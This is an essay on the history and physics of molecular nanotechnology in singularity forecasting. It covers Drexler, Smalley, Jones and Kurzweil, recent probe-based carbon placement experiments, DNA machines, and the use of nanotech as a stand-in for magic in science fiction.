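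Finally, people expected nanotechnology to make goods cheap. Miller remembers talk of an "everything box" that would make whatever its owner wanted at home. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick asked in 1998 why anyone would steal another person's goods when they could make their own. Hall later devoted part of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* to nanotechnology, and Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* introduces it as a technology that would leave past growth trends "in the dust", if we can believe the hype.

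Relying on one invention for all of this made the whole scenario look more likely than it was. Suppose a scenario needs four separate breakthroughs, each with a 30 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four is under 1 per cent. If nanotechnology also has a 30 per cent chance and would deliver all four, the chance rises to 30 per cent. But even with assemblers, somebody would still have to invent a brain scanner or a cure for old age. If each of the four applications has an independent, even chance of working once assemblers exist, the chance of getting all four falls back to about 2 per cent.

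### More's surge

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, More argued that a superintelligence that can design anything still has to wait for someone to build its designs. He was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but doubted that the world would then change within hours or weeks. He thought that idea came more easily to computer scientists than to economists.

More expected superintelligences to join the existing economy, where their need for money and cooperation would tie them to slower organisations. They would pull those organisations along and speed up the whole economy somewhat. The size of the effect would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and a few would make little difference. He cited the computer as a precedent. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise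 their work. More's "surge" is change much faster than anything in history but still continuous.

He thought physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". If every town already had nanofactories, a superintelligence could send out a design in the morning and people could have the product by the afternoon. This is probably the best reason for including nanotechnology in a singularity scenario. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones notes that Kurzweil also relied on nanotechnology to connect machine superintelligence with control over the physical world.

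The exception is narrower than it looks, though, because nanotechnology would speed up manufacturing without removing More's separate delays of money and cooperation. Suppose a superintelligence designs a new kind of power station in a second. Building the factory for its parts takes 18 months, and getting the permits, land and customers takes another six. Nanofactories would cut the 18 months to a day or so, but the other six months would remain.

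If nanotechnology has to come before superintelligence, people have to develop it at human speed, but if superintelligence comes first, there is still at least one physical delay while the first assembler is built. Anyone who wanted the world to change in days therefore had a reason to predict that nanotechnology would arrive first, regardless of progress in the laboratories.

In the same discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford put the general objection in mathematical terms. Any singularity, he wrote, can be made non-singular by "a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly and that power and support sometimes fail. If growth is hyperbolic, with dx/dt = kx², subtracting a resistance of cx³ makes x level off at k/c. But if the resistance is only cx and x starts above c/k, x still goes to infinity in finite time. So resistance prevents the singularity only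 if it grows at least as fast as the process it resists. More's slow organisations might provide that kind of resistance, since a larger economy has more of them to persuade. Nanotechnology appealed to people who thought it would keep the physical part of the resistance small.

### When AI looked no closer

As More noticed, people who heard Vinge's argument seldom objected to the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Far more of them doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI at all. They had some reason to, because the market for expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules, had collapsed in the late 1980s, and Japan's ten-year national project to build intelligent computers had ended without producing any.

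Nanotechnology was faring much better than AI. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. This was a long way from building a machine, because the atoms were extremely cold and barely stuck to the surface. But anyone could see from the picture that the researchers had put individual atoms where they wanted them, and AI had no comparable picture.

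Broderick's *The Spike*, first published in 1997 and titled after his name for the singularity, shows how nanotechnology and AI looked to a sympathetic observer. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) presents Drexler as the writer who stresses nanotechnology and Vinge as the one who stresses AI, and adds that AI might well need nanotechnology to succeed. Broderick also scored ideas for "bogosity", the share of wishful thinking in them, from zero for evolution to ten for a flat Earth. He thought many scientists would rate the near-term prospects of nanotechnology only a little below parapsychology. He gave them a five, the same score he gave the supposed rise towards human-level AI and superintelligence. He also quoted Drexler's 1988 warning that the field's wild-sounding ideas would attract "flaky thinkers".

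People outside these circles mostly chose neither. Broderick describes a 1996 US Air Force study in which over 200 participants imagined the world of 2025. They consulted nanotechnology experts, among many others, but none of their six scenarios included a truly discontinuous technology.

### Joy's warning and gray goo

The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported that Joy had challenged technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. The products of these technologies might copy themselves, and making them would require knowledge but not rare materials or large facilities, so a small group could do enormous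 damage. He proposed abandoning some lines of research, and critics called him a Luddite.

Joy's essay linked nanotechnology to AI more closely than most did. He had heard about the singularity from Kurzweil, and he expected electronics made from single molecules to keep computers improving for another 30 years, until they were a million times as powerful. Intelligent robots could then follow. Ball thinks nanotechnology was Joy's main worry because it might make such robots possible.

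The most famous danger in the essay was gray goo, Drexler's name for replicators that escape and consume the living world. Freitas and Merkle reprint the original warning, in which tough artificial bacteria spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler chose the name to show that replicators could outcompete life and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass, not to describe their colour or texture. Gray goo took up very little of his book, but the magazine Omni spread the idea in the same year.

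The claim that this would take days turned out to be the weak part of the scenario. Robert Freitas answered Joy in 2000 with the first quantitative analysis. Replicators that digest living things give off heat, so the faster they work, the easier they are to detect. He calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish. That would still be a catastrophe, but it would leave time to notice and respond.

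By 2004, Drexler wished he had never used the term "grey goo". That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers have no use for anything resembling a runaway replicator, since his proposed desktop factory works without one. If so, a runaway replicator could escape by accident only if someone had deliberately built it. Their argument doesn't cover someone who builds one as a weapon, and Drexler came to see arms control as the far greater problem. The Royal Society, to which Prince Charles had taken his concerns, also concluded in 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far off for regulators to worry about.

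### What Kurzweil predicted

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave nanotechnology its largest role. He expected three overlapping revolutions. Genetics would keep the body going, nanotechnology would rebuild it along with the rest of the physical world, and robotics, by which he meant human-level AI, would matter most. Nanotechnology would come before AI. It would probably supply the next generation of computers, and nanobots would scan the brain so that engineers could copy its methods.

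He also gave dates, which makes him easier to check than most.

| Forecast in 2005 | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes, or another new technology, take over from flat silicon chips | From about 2020 | AI still runs on silicon |
| Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Nanobots scan living brains from inside | 2020s | Detailed scanning still destroys the brain |
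| Nanotechnology devices make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | No such device exists |
| A computer passes the Turing test by conversing like a person | 2029 | Language models have passed short versions |
| The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecasts about nanotechnology have failed or look very likely to, while his forecast about AI looks good, perhaps even cautious. This is awkward for his method, because he derived both from the same law of accelerating returns. Part of the problem is that his evidence included the exponential growth of nanotechnology patents and citations. That growth was real, but it reflected the popularity of a word that covered several different things, and most of the work had little to do with assemblers. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* separates Drexler's radical version from the incremental and evolutionary kinds that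 excited industry, which include drug-delivery capsules and tiny semiconductor structures for lasers.

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045. Nanobots are still essential to his forecast, and he expects them to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to computers. But he now expects AI to come from neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which needed no brain scans or nanotubes. AI then helps to develop medicine and nanotechnology, whereas in the 2005 book nanotechnology helped to produce AI.

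### Attention moves to AI

Fear of nanotechnology faded fairly recently. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons and the same for superintelligent AI. *Why won't nanotech kill us all*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why a danger that was among the most feared fifteen years earlier had almost dropped out of discussion. The simplest answer came from a commenter, who wrote that progress had been much slower than worried people expected.

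Drexler also turned to AI, the subject of his long 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*. In autumn 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off a public argument about human extinction that was about AI from the start. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the warnings were not new, and mentions Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence.

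Hall blames politics for the failure of nanotechnology. Government money attracted established scientists, who found it easier to discredit Drexler's programme than to compete with it. There is some truth in this, since Miller describes Drexler as a man whom the field had pushed out. But Jones doubts that it explains much. Science has no central authority, proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career, and American quarrels did not bind researchers in China. If assemblers had been easy, someone there would probably have built one by now. Jones thinks their advocates underestimated the practical difficulties and perhaps also learned the wrong lessons from the cell, both of which are questions of chemistry and physics.

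Nanoscale research continued without the grand promise. Jones cites the covid vaccines, whose particles assemble themselves and carry genetic instructions into cells. They are the closest thing yet to a medical nanobot, and they work much more like a cell than a machine shop. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* calls this a failure of metaphor, in which the advertised future collapses while the work behind it continues. Gizmodo's *Remember when nanotech was the next big thing* describes the same sales language in the nanotechnology and AI booms, including appeals to Moore's law.

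Chislenko had a more general explanation in 1998. He thought people naturally give most attention to whatever is just about to peak, and that all of history then looks like a preparation for it. Forecasters had been excited in turn about population, energy, space, and computer memory and speed. Nanotechnology and AI could easily be added to his list, although AI systems, unlike assemblers, already do things that people pay for. In Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones accepts that AI is the one part of the singularity programme with obviously rapid progress.

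Many people who expect a singularity now assume that AI will also deliver nanotechnology. Jones considers this plausible if politics was the only obstacle, since a machine could continue the work that Drexler's supporters had to stop. He is less sure that AI would help if the design was mistaken. A capable AI could presumably learn better lessons from biology than people did. But it might then build something more like a vaccine particle than an assembler, and we couldn't assume that it would have an assembler's speed or range of products.

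## Whether molecular assemblers could be built

Nobody has built a molecular assembler or shown that a law of physics forbids one. Critics have argued that single molecules are too hard to pick up and release, and that tiny machine parts would shake, stick or change shape. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. His objections got most of the attention, but those Jones made a few years later have held up better.

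### Smalley's fingers

In 2001, Smalley argued in Scientific American that an assembler could never work, for two reasons he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

In his fat-fingers objection, Smalley argued that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need a separate manipulator for every atom involved, and that these would not all fit because manipulators are also made of atoms. He estimated that when two atoms bond, between five and fifteen nearby atoms move as well, all within about a nanometre. His sticky-fingers objection is that an atom will bond to whatever is holding it, so the manipulator often won't be able to release it in the right place.

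The fat-fingers objection assumes that an assembler has to grip every atom near the reaction, which Drexler had never proposed. In his design, the arm holds one reactive molecule, and the bonds inside that molecule keep its other atoms roughly in place. He and several colleagues replied in 2001 that enzymes and ribosomes also control reactions without a finger for each atom. This seems to fully answer the objection as Smalley stated it.

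The sticky-fingers objection assumes that the tool holds its cargo at least as tightly as the product will. Some tools do, but a chemist can look for one that holds the cargo less tightly. Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had already shown a simple case of such a transfer in 1999. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the current between them, to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. The tip released the molecule, although the experimenters controlled the transfer with voltage and current as well as position. Stickiness therefore doesn't make assemblers impossible, but each kind of reaction needs its own solution, and Drexler had no tested tool for the reactions he needed most.

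### The exchange in Chemical & Engineering News

Drexler continued the argument in open letters, and he and Smalley debated in print in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates.

Smalley now dropped his argument about fingers. He accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute reported as a change of mind. But he objected that enzymes work in water, and that a machine that depends on them can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. He asked what kind of chemistry an assembler would use without water, since chemists had not found one that could replace enzymes.

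Smalley slightly overstated enzymes' need for water. The chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in almost dry organic solvents, though this does little to show that enzymes could make steel. Drexler's main reply was that his factories would contain no enzymes and would rely on mechanosynthesis in a vacuum.

Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together along a few directions isn't enough, because many atoms have to move in the right way at the same time and a simple mechanical arm controls only a few of those movements. This is a much better objection than fat fingers, which misdescribed the machine, but it doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible. Many reactions in a flask give mostly one product even though nobody steers the molecules. However, a chemist can purify the contents of the flask afterwards, whereas an assembler that puts an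 atom in the wrong place has to repair the damage or discard the part. Whether assemblers could work therefore depends on how often the reactions go wrong, and in 2003 nobody had measured this for the carbon reactions in Drexler's designs.

The exchange ended with Smalley accusing Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. The next year, The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That was roughly true if it meant that nobody had shown it to be impossible, but nobody had made one of his reactions work either.

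### Jones on heat

Jones published "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture" in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. On its contents page, the magazine said that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute pointed out that Jones hadn't made this claim, and quoted his earlier book *Soft Machines*, where he had written of Drexler's approach, "I do not think that this approach fundamentally contradicts any physical laws". He complained instead that its supporters underestimated the engineering. In *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he explained that his target was the mechanical style of nanotechnology, and that someone could describe a singularity without it.

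Jones thought singularity writers were wrong to argue that, because blind evolution produced working machines from soft protein, engineers with diamond and good design software ought to do far better. Biological machines are soft because they use the conditions inside a cell. At that scale, water is effectively as thick as molasses, molecules constantly bombard every part, and surfaces that come close together tend to stick. Biological machines let random motion carry molecules around, for example, and they assemble themselves when matching surfaces stick.

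Freitas and Merkle replied with nine points, and Jones answered each in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, published on Soft Machines in February 2009.

Freitas and Merkle argued that biological motors need random thermal motion but diamond ones don't. Jones agreed, but said this was the problem, because the motion only disturbs a motor that can't use it. He also expected very small diamond parts to be rather floppy, even though a large block of diamond is extremely stiff.

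We can estimate how much the floppiness matters. If an arm's tip has stiffness s, meaning the force needed to push it sideways by a given distance, then heat makes it wobble in each sideways direction by a typical distance of

√(kT/s)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The chance that the tip is more than a distance d from its target at a given moment is

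exp(−s·d²/2kT)

Suppose that a placement fails if it is off by 0.1 nanometres, about two-thirds the length of a bond between carbon atoms. The arm Drexler designed has a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. The table compares it with an arm a tenth as stiff.

| Stiffness | Temperature | Typical wobble | Chance of a ruinous miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 N/m | Room temperature | 0.013 nm | 1 in 13 trillion |
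| 2.5 N/m | Room temperature | 0.041 nm | 1 in 20 |
| 2.5 N/m | 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 0.021 nm | 1 in 130,000 |

Heat is hardly a problem if the arm is as stiff as Drexler calculated, but if it is ten times softer, perhaps because of a weak joint, the machine is useless at room temperature. Cooling would help much more than Jones's remark in Soft Machines suggests. Liquid nitrogen only halves the wobble, as he said, but that makes errors thousands of times rarer.

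### Surfaces, friction and sealed machines

Diamond parts also might not keep their shape. Atoms at the surface of a crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside, which leaves some of their bonds unfilled. Unless other atoms, usually hydrogen, fill those bonds, the surface may rearrange itself or turn into graphite. Freitas and Merkle said that most diamond particles are stable if their surfaces are properly capped in this way. Jones cited calculations from 2003 in which the surfaces of capped particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres wide rearranged anyway. He concluded that stability depends on size and shape, and that one can know it for a given part only by calculation or experiment. This doesn't rule out diamond machinery, but designers would have to check that each part is stable.

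The disagreement about friction was similar. When two rigid crystals slide past each other with their atoms out of alignment, friction can almost disappear, an effect called superlubricity. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that experimenters had demonstrated it. Jones accepted this but noted that their argument applied to "properly designed rigid nanomachinery". He wanted simulations of actual moving parts, because a part that flexes can turn its motion into heat.

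Several of the other points concern medical robots more than assemblers. Freitas and Merkle argued that coatings can stop proteins from sticking to a robot. Jones replied that such coatings work fairly well in a test tube but poorly in the body, for reasons nobody fully understands. Freitas and Merkle also said that the robot's gears would be safe inside a sealed housing. Jones agreed that sealing protects a computer chip, but a chip exchanges only electrical signals with its surroundings, while a robot that repairs cells has to let some molecules through and keep all others out. He had not seen a convincing design for such an opening.

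This objection is considerably weaker against the desktop factory than against Kurzweil's nanobots. The factory also needs openings for feedstock, but its owners can supply one purified chemical, while a robot in the blood has to cope with thousands of different molecules.

Freitas and Merkle also said that a product doesn't have to work under the conditions in which a factory makes it. Jones called this "a fair point as far as it goes". It weakens a claim in his 2008 article that machines restricted to a vacuum and low temperatures would have almost no economic importance. A commenter on Soft Machines replied that an automated system that made solar cells or chemical plants would pay for itself even if it needed liquid helium. Jones answered that companies do use extreme vacuum or liquid helium, and find them "very, very painful and expensive", but he couldn't immediately think of a commercial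 process that needed both. The commenter seems right in principle, but only if the machines are very productive, because a factory that places a few atoms a day won't earn enough to pay for its helium.

Finally, Freitas and Merkle said that nobody had yet done intense research on diamond machinery, so its lack of progress meant little. Jones replied that both of them had held research jobs in the field, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited IBM's 1990 report on moving xenon atoms, which he took as a sign of how many people were working on moving single atoms. This doesn't fully answer Freitas and Merkle, because most of those people weren't trying to build machines. Jones accepted that none of his objections was "a proof of physical impossibility".

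### The National Research Council's review

The US Congress asked for an official opinion in 2003, when it passed a law to fund nanotechnology. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, gave its opinion in a 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*. The Council's committee examined Drexler's calculations and did not find assemblers impossible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could carry out, or their speed, error rates and energy efficiency. Nor could anyone predict which line of research might lead to systems much better than biological ones.

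The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. This was sensible because Drexler's case depends on calculated error rates, which researchers can check only by trying the reactions many times and counting the failures.

### Moving atoms with probes

Unlike IBM's xenon atoms, the atoms in a solid object form strong bonds, which are much harder to make and break at a chosen place. In 2003, a Japanese group led by Noriaki Oyabu pulled selected silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put atoms back, using only mechanical force. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature in about an hour and a half by swapping atoms between a probe and a surface. These experiments succeeded, but a pattern one atom thick can't do much as a machine.

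Diamond, the material that Freitas and Merkle wanted to use, proved especially difficult. Their early work was almost entirely computer simulation. In one early study, a simulated tool containing germanium was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but it failed four times out of five. The study also found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, which would be a serious problem in a factory with billions of arms. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool placed the atoms correctly every time.

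The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had criticised the plan in 2004, agreed to try the experiments. His group at Nottingham began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few poor images of the surface. On silicon, an experimenter can often restore a blunted probe by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the probe to a metal sample for each repair. They switched to silicon, and the simulations of diamond tools went untested.

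### Carbon on silicon, 2025 and 2026

The most advanced results, whose authors include Freitas and Merkle, come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government put $40 million into the company's $220 million project. A sister company that prints banknotes hoped to use the technology for unforgeable security features.

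Experimenters usually don't know exactly which atoms are at the tip of a scanning probe. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by inverting the usual arrangement. Their probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and the sharp tips are molecules standing on the sample below, each on three legs. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, the microscope produces an image of the probe, so the experimenters can see the surface they are building on. They can change tools by moving to another molecule.

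The same molecules also do the chemistry. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place a pair of carbon atoms:

1. Hydrogen covers the silicon, which keeps it from reacting. A pulse of voltage removes two hydrogen atoms and leaves two reactive sites.
2. A higher voltage knocks an iodine atom off the end of a tool molecule, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
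3. The experimenters line up the tool with the two sites and set the voltage to zero, so that only movement can drive the reaction.
4. They bring the probe and tool together, pull them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they try again 0.05 nanometres closer.
5. When the image changes, they check the result with an unused tool molecule.

They repeated this to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. The patterns survived for days or weeks in the microscope.

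Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used similar tools on bare silicon. The table gives the success rates from all three papers.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
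| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place another pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
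| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These experiments are the best test so far of Smalley's objections. The "sticky fingers" problem depends on which bond breaks first. In the original tool, a germanium atom holds the carbon pair with a calculated strength of 5.21 electron-volts, and the new bond to the silicon surface has a strength of 5.18. These are so close that it isn't surprising the tool left its carbon on bare silicon only about half the time. In many of the other attempts, it kept the carbon and tore out a silicon atom as well. Blue and colleagues then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the strength of the tool's bond to 5.49 electron-volts. The new tool never released its carbon and removed a silicon atom every time, which makes it useful for taking a surface apart.

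Smalley's final objection, that simple mechanical movement can't control a reaction, also looks too strong. In all the reactions in the table, the experimenters lined up the tool and then moved it straight up and down. Much of the remaining control came from how the surface was prepared, because the hydrogen left the carbon pair few other places to bond. But these experiments used one kind of fragment on one kind of surface, at temperatures where almost nothing moves by itself. Drexler's factories would need many different reactions, most of which nobody has tried.

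There are reasons for caution about the results themselves. All the authors work or have worked for the company, which has applied for patents and keeps the underlying data private. As of June 2026, the work on placing carbon had not yet been peer reviewed (Future Timeline, 2026). The authors infer what they have built by comparing microscope images with simulations. Their evidence for the basic carbon pair seems good, partly because other methods have produced the same structure, but the four-carbon chain is new, so the case for it depends more on the simulations.

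### DNA and protein machines

Jones's preferred route has produced machines with more moving parts, and it can start from machines that already work. When a bacterium copies its DNA, its enzymes add roughly a thousand units per second and leave at most about one lasting mistake per billion units. This accuracy comes from checking each unit and repairing errors afterwards. The bacterial ribosome makes far more mistakes, about one for every 1,000 to 10,000 amino acids, but the cell tolerates them because it can discard a bad protein and make another.

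The artificial versions are much slower. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them together. Each amino acid took about 12 hours, although vast numbers of the machines worked at the same time. In 2016, the group made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo, swings it across and releases it when chemists change the acidity of the solution. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the cargo molecules arrived. At the California Institute of Technology, Lulu Qian's group made a DNA robot that walks over a surface and sorts two kinds of cargo. It took about a day to sort six molecules, with a success rate of about 80 per cent.

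Movement can be much faster than this. In 2018, a group in Munich used electric fields to swing an arm made of DNA between positions within milliseconds. The arm could carry molecules, but it didn't build anything.

Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers should begin by designing proteins, and AI has recently made this much easier. In 2025, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported new enzymes, designed with AI, that cut a common type of chemical bond in several steps. The real structures matched the designs to within about a tenth of a nanometre. Designers can now choose both a protein's shape and the reaction it catalyses, at least for some simple reactions. But these enzymes float in water and act only when the right molecule drifts into them. They are good evidence for the kind of nanotechnology that Jones expected, but they don't show whether stiff machines in a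 vacuum would work.

### The distance to a machine that copies itself

The X-shaped pattern contains 18 carbon atoms, while Drexler allowed a billion for his replicator, and this difference in size may not be the biggest obstacle.

Errors are a more immediate problem. Multiplying the four success rates for building two four-carbon chains side by side gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the whole sequence, which places only eight atoms. Removing silicon atoms worked in all 163 attempts, but that is too few to show that errors are rare enough, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. To establish a rate below one in a billion, experimenters would need about three billion attempts without a failure. The arm Drexler proposed could make that many attempts in 50 minutes, but it hasn't been built.

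Correcting mistakes would make the target easier to reach. Blue and colleagues found that their tool sometimes left a loose silicon atom on the surface, which they could go back and remove. Cells rely on the same general approach, so an assembler wouldn't necessarily need a perfect tool. It would need to detect and undo each mistake, which takes extra time and machinery.

The method used by Cowie and colleagues is also far too slow for an assembler. Their main text gives no time per transfer, but they take a new image after every small step. If each transfer took ten minutes, a billion would take 19,000 years, and one microscope would be 600 million times slower than Drexler's arm. Automating the work with software and running many probes at once could help, but the improvements would have to be enormous.

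The largest gap is that the microscope makes none of its own parts. Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair before the experimenters move on to a fresh one. Chemists make these molecules in ordinary glassware, and each has nearly 50 atoms, more than twice as many as the X. So the machine can't yet build even the tip of its tool, let alone the positioning system, the vacuum chamber or the refrigerator. The collaboration that Freitas and Merkle led in the 2000s had hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030.

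DNA researchers have come closer, in a limited sense, to making structures that copy themselves. In 2017, a group at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that served as templates for more rafts. Over 24 cycles, the number of rafts grew exponentially, as in Drexler's bottle of replicators, to more than seven million times the original number. But the researchers controlled each cycle with heat and ultraviolet light, and they supplied the folded pieces ready-made, so the rafts copied only the arrangement of the pieces.

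Cells are machines that do make their own parts. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced a bacterium's genome to 473 genes, fewer than in any other cell known to grow on its own in the laboratory. The bacterium still needed a rich supply of nutrients and took about three hours to divide, and the researchers didn't know what nearly a third of its genes were for.

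## The charge that nanotechnology stands in for an explanation

Critics complain that people who write about the singularity use the word "nanotechnology" where an explanation should be. Even a working assembler would not answer this complaint. Canavan (2008), in *The Rapture of the Nerds*, quotes a Guardian interview with the novelist Charles Stross, whose own books are full of such machines. Stross thought that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and added too much to it. He said the singularity, along with nanotechnology, had become "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything". He also called it a placeholder for "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase he credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod.

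The charge combines three complaints, and people who make it don't always say which one they mean.

One complaint is that writers credit nanotechnology with an extraordinary result without describing the steps that produce it. A story might say that nanotechnology cures cancer, for example, without explaining how the machines find a tumour, what they do to it or where they get their energy.

Another objection is that nanotechnology is described without limits, and a technology that could do anything gives no basis for predicting what will happen. Suppose a forecaster considers ten equally likely futures. If nanotechnology could produce any of them equally well, taking it into account leaves each with a 10 per cent chance. If she says instead that the machines need a supply of purified molecules, she might put 60 per cent on the futures in which somebody controls that supply, and other people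 could later check whether she was right.

The remaining complaint is that many writers say nobody can know the future after a singularity, and then predict health, long life and free goods, which people already wanted. A writer who stops there may miss stranger possibilities.

All three complaints could be fair even if assemblers worked perfectly. Around 1900, shops sold electric belts as a cure for almost any illness. Some of the belts did produce a current, but calling them electric did not explain how a current would heal a kidney.

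### Nanotechnology in fiction

Much of the evidence comes from fiction. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Nanotechnology*, many writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect science, take the technology for granted. In Peter F. Hamilton's *The Reality Dysfunction* (1996), for example, people use "nanonics" to communicate almost telepathically with machines. In later episodes of the television comedy *Red Dwarf*, the writers sometimes use nanobots to rescue the plot. The entry contrasts real research, which still has to solve the problems of mass production and control, with fiction, where "the practical issues are easily waved aside".

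Novelists can reasonably leave a technology unexplained, as they do with refrigerators. Scientific American cites a famous sentence by Robert Heinlein, "The door dilated", which puts readers in a strange future in three words. Readers don't need to know how the door works, because nothing in the story depends on it. Leaving a technology unexplained becomes a problem when the plot depends on a machine's abilities and the author hasn't decided their limits.

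Game Rant claims that most stories about nanomachines would work just as well with the word "magic" in place of "nanotechnology". That is true of Ian Watson's 1989 novella *Nanoware Time*, in which aliens inject people with machines that let them command demons from a parallel dimension, and the demons can push a starship across the galaxy.

The physicist Chad Orzel reached a similar view when a reader who had to teach a university course asked him for novels with some basis in existing science. In *Literary Poll*, Orzel (2008) could recommend almost nothing except Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*. He thought most other writers used nanotechnology "to shoehorn magic into an SF setting", though he admitted he could have read more widely.

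In Gizmodo's *Gray Goo Can’t Do All The Things You Say It Can Do*, the science-fiction writer Christopher Bradley complains that no technology has done so little and gone so far in literature. He also objects to "magical scenarios where nanotechnology can do anything and everything". The first claim is wrong, because time machines have done even less and gone further in literature. His objection to nanotechnology that can do everything is much better, and it would hold however much nanotechnology achieved in reality.

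### Heat without fuel

The novelist Edward M. Lerner has thrown books across the room for using nanotechnology in place of an explanation. Writing for Reactor, he argues that Arthur C. Clarke's law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, doesn't justify assuming that a technology nobody has invented can produce whatever magical result an author wants. His main objection is that fictional nanobots seldom have an energy supply. He says authors should explain why nanobots that live on sunlight would do better than algae, or why nanobots that live on chemicals around them would do better than bacteria.

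Lerner's questions have possible answers, but each answer brings a limit. Ordinary solar panels turn about 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, several times the share that algae store, so small machines might well beat algae at collecting light. But they would have to spread out over a surface and would stop at night unless they could store energy. Lerner also argues that any electromagnetic waves carrying power or instructions to nanobots would have to be X-rays, because an antenna has to match the wavelength. This seems too strict, since a robot 100 nanometres long would match ultraviolet light, but ultraviolet wouldn't reach a robot deep inside a patient.

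According to Scientific American, almost everyone who writes nanotechnology fiction does seem to know that busy machines give off heat. Some of Watson's volunteers die because the machines cook their brains. In Greg Bear's *Slant* (1997), four people die in an illegal clinic after someone badly reprograms machines meant for gardens.

In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, heat from millions of tiny processors in a woman's blood burns her up from the inside, but Stephenson doesn't explain where the energy comes from. Heating an adult from body temperature to boiling point takes about 13 million joules. A resting body gets about 100 watts from its food, so the processors would need its entire output for a day and a half, even if no heat escaped. Burning her to ash would take far more.

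### Stross's own novel

Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) has drawn the same complaint he made about other writers. An alien visitor called the Festival arrives at a backward colony and gives people anything they ask for in return for stories or information. Rebels obtain "cornucopia machines", which take matter apart and rebuild it as any goods their owners want, and the old order collapses within days.

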